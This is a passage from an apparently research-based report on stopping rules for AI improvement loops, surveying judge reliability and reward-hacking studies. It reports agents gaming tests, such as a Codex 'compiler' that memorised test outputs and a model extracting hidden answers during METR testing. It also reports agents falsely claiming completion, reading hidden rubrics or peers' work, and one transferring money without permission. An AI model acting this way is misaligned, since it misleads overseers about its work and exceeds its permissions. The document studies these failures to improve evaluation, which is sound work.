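A user rarely knows which row applies. A direct way to find out is to run the loop past its normal stopping point, save every version, and apply a held-out check to several of them, such as the first draft and rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. HedgeTune needs similar data to choose the number of drafts. Testing the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary answers is not enough, because *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that this accuracy does not by itself predict how well a model trained on the judge's scores will perform.

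The main sign that quality is falling is a drop in the held-out score from one round to the next. A widening gap between the judge's score and the held-out score is not enough, since with purely random errors the gap widens while quality is still improving. A falling held-out score suggests over-optimisation if the judge's score is rising, but if both are falling, the revisions may simply be damaging good work.

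The test needs enough tasks to distinguish a fall from a plateau. Suppose the held-out score is out of 10 and its change between rounds 4 and 16 has a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks. With 25 tasks, the average change has a standard error of 0.4, so an observed drop of half a point could easily be chance. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.2, and the same drop would be fairly convincing evidence of a real fall. A user who uses these tasks to choose among many versions of the loop needs new tasks to check the chosen version, as with autoresearch's validation text.

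The held-out check must also cover what the score leaves out. In the coverage example, hidden tests could show that the program still works after round 16, but someone would have to measure its size or try to read it to find out whether it had become harder to maintain.

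## Can a loop tell from its own signals when to stop?

A held-out check on trial tasks can show where quality peaks, but in everyday use most loops have only their own signals, such as the agent's statement that it has finished, the judge's score or the results of its tests. Usually the loop is also optimising those signals. In the report example, the judge's score is used both to guide each revision and to determine when to stop. A 9 for the first draft is fairly good evidence of quality, because the generator hadn't yet seen the judge's comments, but a 9 after six rounds is weaker evidence, because the generator has had six chances to find out what the judge overrates.

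*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a reason to expect this. A higher score requires better work where the judge is accurate but is easier to get where the judge is wrong, so optimisation tends to drift towards the judge's mistakes. A marginal-gain rule based on the score, like that of Hammar and colleagues, counts the undeserved points as a gain and lets the loop continue. A flat score is more useful than a rising one, since another round probably achieves little if even the score has stopped improving, though quality may have peaked several rounds earlier.

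Some loops rely on the model's own judgement to decide when to stop. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026), a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it. The loop ends when the critique is the single word "CONFIRMED", when the model's stated confidence reaches a chosen level, or when the loop reaches a cap. The first two conditions are only as reliable as the model's assessment of its own work.

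### Agents' reports of their own progress

Wang, Wang and Wu tested that knowledge on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They told the agent to end every message with one of four labels, meaning that it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but had more to do, or had finished. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. For example, a task counted as unfinished if the customer's connection was still too slow, even if the agent had reported that it was finished.

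Of the eleven models that attempted all the telephone-support tasks, four left the label out of about 90% or more of their messages. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for four generations of OpenAI models that usually included one.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
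| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

Most of the wrong labels partway through a task named a stage the task had already passed (82–90% of them in the five models that did worst at this point). These errors do little harm, because the agent still has to continue. The other 10–18% marked the task as complete, and a program that stopped on those labels would have left the customer's problem unsolved.

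GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake and labelled about half of its finished tasks as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for about 36% of theirs. Some of these labels may reflect a different definition of "finished". In some tasks the correct last step was to transfer the customer to a human, and a model might not count that as solving the problem. Excluding those tasks, Astra never reported completion in the 42 cases where the work was done but the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. A careful technician might also wait for that confirmation. A loop that relied on these reports would seldom stop too early but would often run longer than necessary.

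Astra also wrapped every reply in a data format that the researchers' program did not expect, so the program could not read any of its labels. The table shows the results after the researchers removed the wrapper from Astra's and GPT-5.6 Sol's replies.

In a second test, with scripted conversations, Wang, Wang and Wu withdrew a tool the agent needed for the last step and stated that another system would handle that step. The same amount of work remained, yet false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. An agent could reasonably think that its own part was over, but a program that reads "completed" cannot distinguish this from a finished task.

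### How programs interpret the signal

Wang, Wang and Wu surveyed seventeen frameworks and found that thirteen let the model's output decide whether to continue. They also read the source code of five programs that run inside products such as voice assistants and home automation. All five check whether the model has called a tool, and some also limit the number of rounds. In OpenHands, a coding agent, a reply with text but no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", although the program has a separate status for stuck agents. An agent that pauses to explain a difficulty can therefore be recorded as having completed its task.

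The researchers compared two ways to end a run, using eight models in twelve scripted scenarios. In the first, a run ended when the model replied without calling a tool, and 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted. The second also required a progress label, and the models completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks. Only 1.6% of runs in the second set-up ended with a false claim of completion, while 22.7% ended because the label was missing. This set-up also gave the models extra instructions about reporting, so the comparison does not show how much of the shortfall came from missing labels.

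### Reports of improvement

A program can check whether a customer-service task is finished. When the goal is only to improve something, the agent has to report whether the latest version is better, which is harder. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a web page so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from features such as text length, page size and the number of steps.

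The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, and a report that is always positive can't indicate when to stop. Sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of the rounds. A loop that relied on the agent's claims kept every change and ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. The experiment was a pilot with one agent, and real visitors do not follow a formula, so the percentages mean little for other tasks.

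Some models are more critical of their own changes than others. In the experiment in which models rewrote their own system prompts, Stroganov also counted how many drafts each model discarded and how many test conversations it held per version. The figures cover all nine runs per model, including those in which the model was told to become happier or was given no goal.

| Model | Drafts discarded | Test conversations per version | Runs that ended with a declaration |
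|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 14.1 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 18.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 43.8% | 5.3 | 2 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 18.1% | 5.0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8% | 2.7 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 2.8 | 1 of 9 |

The results only partly support the idea that models recognise when to stop if they test their changes properly. The two Claude models and GPT-4o fit this explanation, but Gemini-3 Pro does not, since it discarded more than twice as large a share of its drafts as Grok-4 but stopped less often. The sample has only six models, two of them closely related, so the pattern could also come from some other difference in how the companies trained them.

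### When one more revision helps

A program can use the evaluator's verdicts instead of the agent's claims, but the evaluator makes mistakes too. Wu and colleagues work out when another revision is worthwhile in that case. Let *b* be the probability that the current version is good, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. After one revision, the probability that the version is good becomes

*b*(1 − β) + (1 − *b*)α.

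The first term covers good versions that survive the revision and the second covers bad versions that it repairs. Subtracting *b* gives the expected gain,

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β,

which is positive only if

*b* < α / (α + β).

Suppose revision repairs 30% of bad reports and damages 10% of good ones. Revision then helps on average only if the chance that the report is already good is below 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If that chance is 50%, one revision raises it to 60%. If it is 90%, the same revision lowers it to 84%, because the reviser, though no less skilled, is now more likely to damage a good report than to repair a bad one.

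If a loop revises every report, good or bad, the share of good reports moves towards the boundary from either side, covering 40% of the remaining distance each round. After five rounds, a batch that started at 50% good has risen to 73%, and one that started at 90% has fallen to 76%. With a perfect evaluator, the loop would revise only the bad reports and damage nothing, so five rounds would take the first batch from 50% to 92%. McAndrews's loop worked this way when it stopped at the first program to pass the tests.

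The user can also account for the resources a round uses. If a revision has to raise the probability by at least 5 percentage points to justify them, the boundary in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

### From votes to a decision

The boundary does not depend on the evaluator's errors, but the program needs the evaluator to estimate *b*. Wu and colleagues have the evaluator vote several times on each version and update the estimate with Bayes' rule. Suppose the evaluator accepts a good report 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and the first draft has a 50% chance of being good. If two of three votes are acceptances, the probability that the draft is good becomes

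0.8² × 0.2 / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.3² × 0.7) ≈ 0.67.

That is below 0.75, so the program sends the report back, even though most of the votes were to accept it. After the revision the probability is 0.70, and the evaluator votes again. If all three votes had been to accept, the probability would have been 0.95 and the loop would have stopped at once.

The rule compares stopping now with exactly one more revision, so it ignores that a program can detect and repair some of the damage in later rounds. As a result, it may stop a little early. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so if the evaluator makes the same mistake in all eight votes, the program treats their agreement as strong evidence.

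A more basic limitation concerns over-optimisation. If *Q* is the share of versions that are good, the average acceptance rate is

(1 − ρ₁)*Q* + ρ₀(1 − *Q*),

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. As long as these rates are constant and the evaluator is better than chance, acceptance rises only when quality does. Wu and colleagues suggest that acceptance can rise while quality falls if the evaluator is poor or its error rates change. A poor evaluator alone can't produce this pattern, apart from chance fluctuations, so the error rates have to change. Suppose 80% of reports are good, and the evaluator accepts 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. It accepts 76% overall. If revision then lowers the share of good reports to 70%, but the generator has learned to write bad reports that the evaluator accepts 60% of the time, overall acceptance rises to 81%.

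A generator that exploits the judge causes this kind of change. The program would still interpret the votes using error rates measured before the exploitation began, so its estimate of *b* would be too high. In this case the overestimate happens to stop the loop, but with a bad report.

### Forced revision under stress

Wu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on school mathematics problems, using small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The same model wrote, judged and revised each answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers. "Forced" means five revisions regardless of the votes, and the last column shows a keep-best rule that the researchers designed as a fallback.

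| Setting | No revision | Forced | Calibrated rule | Keep-best with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Llama 8B, stress | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |

The researchers deliberately caused the dramatic collapse under forced revision. In the stress settings, they changed a number or condition in the reviser's copy of the problem, while the evaluator saw the original. In one case, a service charged for every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct but received only four of eight votes to accept it. The reviser's copy said 17 minutes instead of 10, so the reviser answered $40, which received six of eight votes. A reviser with the wrong problem will damage almost any correct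 answer, so the figure of 0.116 shows how bad a loop can get but doesn't indicate what five ordinary revisions would do.

For Qwen 3B under stress, the first revision repaired 32% of wrong answers and damaged 79% of correct ones, so revising is expected to help only when the probability that the answer is correct is below a boundary of 0.29. The calibrated rule made an average of 0.72 revisions per problem. It beat forced revision by 61 percentage points but no revision by only 2.2 (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8), so nearly all of its advantage over forced revision came from leaving answers alone. With Qwen 7B, the rule made no revisions.

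In the favourable setting, where the reviser saw the correct problem, five forced rounds gave the best result. Revision repaired 42% of wrong answers and damaged only 2% of correct ones, so the boundary for stopping was a 0.95 chance that the answer was correct. With an estimated chance of 60%, a program should have continued in this setting and stopped in the stress setting. A fixed confidence threshold, like the one in the loop that uses the model's stated confidence, can't be right in both.

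The rates can also change during a run. Even in the favourable setting, the repair rate dropped from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors had already been fixed. In another test, the researchers cut the first answers short and, from the third round on, corrupted the problem given to the reviser. The share of correct answers rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth. The calibrated rule ended at 69%, well below the peak, because it relied on rates from the first round.

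Those rates also came from outside the loop. Wu and colleagues estimated α and β from up to 300 pairs of answers, one from before a revision and one from after, and they knew which answers were correct. The program decided each new case by itself, but it relied on these earlier estimates of how revision usually affected correctness.

### When the votes carry no information

The calibrated rule failed badly with Llama 8B, whose evaluator accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. Its votes barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, but the program did not detect this. It estimated the evaluator's error rates without labels, by looking for two groups of answers with different acceptance rates. When the groups barely differ, this method can settle on a wrong solution. Here it estimated that the evaluator accepted about 92% of correct answers. The loop therefore treated a correct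 answer with three votes out of eight as almost certainly wrong and rewrote it. The share of correct answers fell from 80% to 22%.

By Wu and colleagues' own formula, the mistake lowers the program's confidence in most of its answers, although they describe it as inflating that confidence. Lower confidence also fits the excessive revision. More data did not improve the estimated false rejection rate, which was 27% with 120 samples and 8% with 300, while the true rate was 61%.

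For such cases they propose a keep-best rule with a margin. The program saves the first answer and replaces it only if a later one gets at least five more of the eight votes. In the billing example, the wrong answer had only two more votes than the correct one, so the program would have kept $75. No later answer can replace one that has four votes, because it would need nine. With Llama, this rule kept 79% of answers correct, about the same as no revision. A keep-best rule without the margin scored 45 points lower.

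The margin lowers accuracy when revision is useful. In the favourable setting, the fallback gave 81% correct answers, compared with 87.5% for forced revision. The researchers chose the margin of five because it worked well across the same settings on which they report results, so it may do less well elsewhere. The rule makes bad revisions less likely to reach the user, but it does not determine when the loop stops, so the agent still runs every round up to the cap.

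Before relying on an evaluator, a user can test whether it distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. The user takes a set of outputs that people have already sorted into good and bad, and compares how often the evaluator accepts each kind. The agent in Park and Choi's experiment would fail this test because it approved every change. Llama's acceptance rates for good and bad outputs would have differed by 3 percentage points.

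### Requiring evidence before the agent stops

Another approach lets the agent propose to stop but requires it to prove that the work is complete. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, somebody writes a contract that lists the answers the task requires, the people, places or dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. During the run, the program records the result of every tool call. To propose stopping, the agent submits a certificate that links each answer to the records behind it and names the calculation used.

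Suppose the task is to find how much sales in the northern region rose from March to April. The agent submits the answer 14,000, cites two database queries and states that it subtracted one result from the other. A verifier, which is ordinary code and not a language model, then goes through these checks:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and matches the records of this run.
2. It contains every required answer.
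3. Both queries exist and succeeded.
4. They cover the northern region in March and April.
5. The contract permits subtraction, and subtracting the two results gives 14,000.

If the agent had used February's figures by mistake, the fourth check would fail. The verifier would then send the agent an instruction to continue, along with the reason. The decision doesn't depend on the agent's confidence or the quality of its prose.

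Liu first tested the verifier on recorded situations from 36 synthetic tasks, with eight faults introduced into each, such as a missing answer or a citation of a nonexistent record. The verifier approved none of the 288 faulty cases. The completion check from an existing agent program approved 252, and a language model that read the full record approved 56. The language model also refused to let the agent stop in 18 of the 36 cases without a fault. But Liu designed most of the faults to violate conditions that the verifier checks, so a perfect score on them is unsurprising.

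In the more informative live test, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash started 22 tasks from either a finished or an unfinished state, with three runs per condition.

| What decided when to stop | Stopped too early (of 66 unfinished starts) | Continued unnecessarily (of 66 finished starts) | Completed with evidence (of 132 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model with the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
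| Evidence verifier | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The verifier eliminated early stopping without reducing the number of completed tasks. Each run took 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens than with the existing program, which added a quarter of a cent. In 35 of the 132 runs, though, the agent never completed the task with adequate evidence. A failed check only means that the agent has not yet shown that the task is complete, so the program still needs a cap or a separate rule for detecting when the agent is stuck.

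Liu claims only that the certificate shows the answer follows from the records, provided that the contract is adequate and the program kept the records accurately. If the sales database is wrong, the verifier will approve a wrong answer that matches it. If the contract omits a requirement, the agent can stop without meeting it. Within those limits, more persuasive writing can't change the verifier's decision, because the verifier doesn't read prose.

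### Where quality is a matter of taste

Nobody can write such a contract for "make this essay more moving". No record of a tool call shows that an essay is moving, and accepting a judge's score of 9 as evidence would establish only that the judge gave a 9. The verifier can still enforce the parts of the request that have definite answers. It could require that the essay be under 650 words and that every event in it appear in the applicant's notes. The second requirement would have kept the essay experiment's invented lawyer out of the final version, although the essay might still be dull.

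The contract could also allow the agent to finish without changing anything. In one of Liu's six types of task, the data needed for an answer were missing, and the agent could complete the task by showing this. An editing agent has no equally good evidence that nothing is worth improving, because even if it shows that it considered and rejected ten changes, an eleventh might have helped.

A better option is to make the contract depend on readers. For example, 20 people could read the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and the loop would continue only if at least 15 preferred the new one. A program can count the votes and confirm that every reader saw both versions. If the two versions are equally good, the loop has about a 2% chance of continuing. But this rule can also stop the loop too soon. If 70% of all readers would prefer the new version, there is a 58% chance that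 fewer than 15 of the 20 choose it. Lowering the requirement to 12 reduces that chance to about 11%, but a revision that is no better then passes 25% of the time.

Such comparisons also provide the labelled pairs that Wu and colleagues' rule requires. If readers mark each essay as acceptable or unacceptable before and after revision, the user can estimate how often revision makes an unacceptable essay acceptable and how often it makes an acceptable one unacceptable. The rule has only these two categories, so it doesn't distinguish a good essay from an excellent one, and its estimates apply only to readers like those who took part.

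Few people will recruit 20 readers for each round. Someone working alone can compare the two versions while a program hides which is newer, and stop the loop after failing to prefer the newer one twice in a row. Occasionally comparing the latest version with the original also helps, because each small change may seem better than the last version while the essay gradually loses the voice the applicant wanted to keep.

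## Do stronger models and separate evaluators solve the problem?

Developers have two reasons to hope that most loops won't need human readers. A stronger model should infer what the user meant, including that an applicant doesn't want an invented lawyer in an essay, even if the rubric doesn't mention it. And an evaluator separate from the generator should make different mistakes, so it should catch errors the generator misses.

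Understanding the user better prevents reward hacking only when the hacking comes from a misunderstanding. A model that understands the user better may also understand the evaluator better and find flaws that a weaker model would miss. Suppose a weak model finds a flaw in 10% of tasks and always exploits it, while a stronger one finds a flaw in 60% of tasks and exploits a third of them. The stronger model exploits a smaller share of the flaws it finds, but it hacks 20% of tasks instead of 10%.

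*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan (not the Pan of the essay study) and colleagues, was an early study of this question. In one experiment, an agent rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, with its earlier tweets in its context. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. The researchers call this output refinement, because the agent uses feedback to rework a text. They also describe policy refinement, in which the agent uses feedback to change what it does. For example, if a payment fails because an account is short of money, the agent may transfer money from another account without permission. Neither larger models nor better prompts eliminated these harmful side effects.

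Those models are several generations old, so their behaviour is weak evidence about current agents. The tweet experiment still shows a limit of separate evaluators. The score left out toxicity, so a second evaluator that also measured only engagement would have approved the same tweets.

### Visible gains that did not carry over

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested stronger models in longer loops, running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task. On 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor. The agent could see how fast the kernel ran by itself, but only the researchers could see how fast a complete model trained with that kernel inside it. On ten other tasks, such as scheduling and packing problems, the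 agent saw its results on a few test cases, and the researchers evaluated it on the full set.

A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the held-back score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the others were reward hacking.

The definition of reward hacking is broad, however, and might include cases where the agent did exactly what it was asked. For example, if a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% overall, which normal variation in timing could hide. The percentages therefore measure how often visible gains failed to carry over, not how often a model exploited an error.

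More steps widened the gap between visible and real gains. After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain, and after 100 steps it was 57.8 points higher. Visible gains spread to many more tasks than real gains did, but this doesn't prove that the kernels got worse.

The researchers compared five configurations. In four of them, the model sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of reward hacking, and any resulting warning appeared in its later prompts. The table shows the reward hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

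| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The improvement from a review after 15% of steps may be luck, since reviews after 10% and 20% do not help. Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on kernels and the worst on the other tasks. The reviews gave the model no new evidence about real performance, because it saw only its code and the visible scores.

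### The compiler that memorised its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same research group at the company Weco AI, has 30 larger programming tasks. Each agent received a specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test runs a query that requires both. The specification already required such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

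Almost all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though no model's gap was zero. The worst gap was also larger for longer programs, rising from 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code to 100 on tasks that needed more than 25,000.

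One of the worst cases involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. A keep-best rule based on the hidden tests would have selected the compiler.

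Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such failures come mostly from a lack of skill, which may be why stronger models did better.

Better visible tests helped on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for it.

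SpecBench also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and this one accepted. Its developers had used a large test suite that contained only valid programs, so the tests never revealed the problem. Half of the hidden tests came from the same suite, so the 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler would do on entirely new tests.

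### Do stronger models cheat less?

Published rates of reward hacking can't be compared directly across models, because studies measure different things. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which counted exploits, but 84% in the kernel study, which counted gains that didn't carry over. For reasons like this, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking and does not infer a general effect of scale.

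Task difficulty also complicates comparisons between stronger and weaker models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as games such as Wordle got harder. Any fixed set of tasks is easier for a stronger model, which therefore has less to gain from cheating. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks close to the limit of its ability.

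METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

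| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far outside the range it can measure. The lowest figure could also be too high, because any cheating METR missed would have counted as success. An improvement loop that uses only the score counts every exploit that works as a success.

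METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent program, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. It also warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

More recent models vary widely in how often they try to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including several built on models released that September. Each task implied that the agent should do its own work but gave it a way to cheat. In a drawing competition, for instance, the agent could open the hidden marking rubric, and in a writing test it could read another candidate's story. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which selected agents tried to cheat. The overall figure averages all ten benchmark categories.

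| Model | Writing | Drawing | Professional documents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 90 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 0 | 55 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 40 | 100 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 40 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 78 |

Opus 5.5, a current model, has a low cheating rate, but Fable 5.1, from the same company, has a rate four times as high. Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity. These results are evidence that greater capability alone does not make models more honest.

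Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy the work, and then opened the file with its next command. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

CheatBench plants opportunities to cheat, so its rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also offers some contrary evidence. It followed a series of agents in which each new version had a rewritten agent program. Reward hacking on kernel tasks declined along the series, although the researchers had not selected the agents for this. They could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

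### Why a judge believes the answer in front of it

A judge that doesn't solve the problem itself can only assess whether an answer looks right. To measure how far a generator can exploit this, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained models on school mathematics problems to produce answers that they themselves would judge correct. In its main experiment, with the small open model Qwen3-4B, training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%.

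The researchers had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. This left room for a larger gap between the pass rate and the share of correct answers, because that gap comes from wrong answers the judge accepts and can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When the model was allowed to reason, it started at 84% correct, and the gap after training was only 9 points. A stronger generator therefore leaves less to exploit, at least until the user gives it harder problems.

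The paper then tested whether other judges would catch the wrong answers. Only the first judge in the table was used during training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the generator) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B (larger, same family) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (different family) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B (different family) | 76% | 92% |
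| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after the training, including those the generator had never faced. The paper calls this a shared blind spot. But even if the three judges in the last row had made independent errors, they would all have accepted

0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 0.47

of the wrong answers. The actual figure of 55% is only somewhat higher. The panel failed mainly because each member was accepting so many wrong answers by itself, and adding more judges of that quality is a slow way to fix this.

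When the researchers trained the generator to satisfy all three judges on the panel, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Making the judge answer first worked better than telling it to be careful. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even with the generator's answer still in view. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

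Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a test without any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected one. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one at random raised the gap between its approval and the hidden test results from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Answering first increased the gap to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first cut the gap from 38 points to 23. A stronger judge therefore helps most when it solves the problem itself rather than reading the answer more carefully.

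Comparing answers with a known solution also worked. In a control run that rewarded exact matches, accuracy rose by about 3 points without inflating the judge's approval. But users rarely have the correct answer in advance, except on trial tasks.

### When there is no right answer

A judge can't write down the correct essay before reading the applicant's, because there are many good essays. The judge could instead commit to a rubric before reading, which *More Convincing, Not More Correct* leaves to future work. This would stop it from adjusting its standards to suit the draft, but the rubric could still omit truthfulness, as the one in the essay experiment did.

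Less evidence exists on separate evaluators for work of this kind, and some of it is discouraging. METR added tasks that require judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. A model that programs extremely well may therefore still judge arguments poorly.

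Open-ended work also seems to offer more opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 models hacked 30.5% of open-ended research tasks without being told to, compared with 2.9% of narrower programming tasks.

The remedies therefore work differently for the two kinds of task.

| Remedy | Tasks with right answers | Judgements of quality |
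|---|---|---|
| Another model as judge | Weak if it only reads the answer, strong if it can solve the problem first | May reward the same persuasive features |
| No shared history | Did not protect judges from answers that training had made convincing | Avoided the inflated scores in the essay experiment |
| Held-out checks | Revealed the fake compiler and the disconnected database features | Cover only requirements that somebody can state and test |
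| Human samples | Useful for finding requirements that the tests omit | Closest to the user's own standard, but slow and expensive |

The program can remove the shared history simply by starting a new conversation for each judgement. That conversation should also leave out what the user hopes to hear. In CheatBench, when the prompt revealed the user's opinion or financial interest, Claude Opus 5.5's probability estimates moved about 10% of the way towards the answer the user favoured. That test concerned forecasts, but an evaluator may be biased in the same way if the prompt reveals which draft the user prefers.

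A held-out check must be inaccessible to the agent, not just left out of its instructions. In CheatBench's drawing competition, six of the nine agents tried to read the hidden rubric in at least some attempts. If the evaluator runs on another machine and returns nothing to the agent, the agent can't open the rubric.

Having a person check a random sample can make an automated judge more trustworthy without anyone reading everything. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 reports from a loop and a person checks 30 at random. If 6 are bad, the true share of bad reports is probably between 8% and 39%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the judge needs work. If none are bad, the share could still be as high as about 10%. The sample should come from the loop's final versions, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

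*More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites earlier research in which human readers, like models, sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer to a correct one, so it matters who checks the work and what they know. For example, the applicant would have noticed the invented lawyer at once, but the graders could not.
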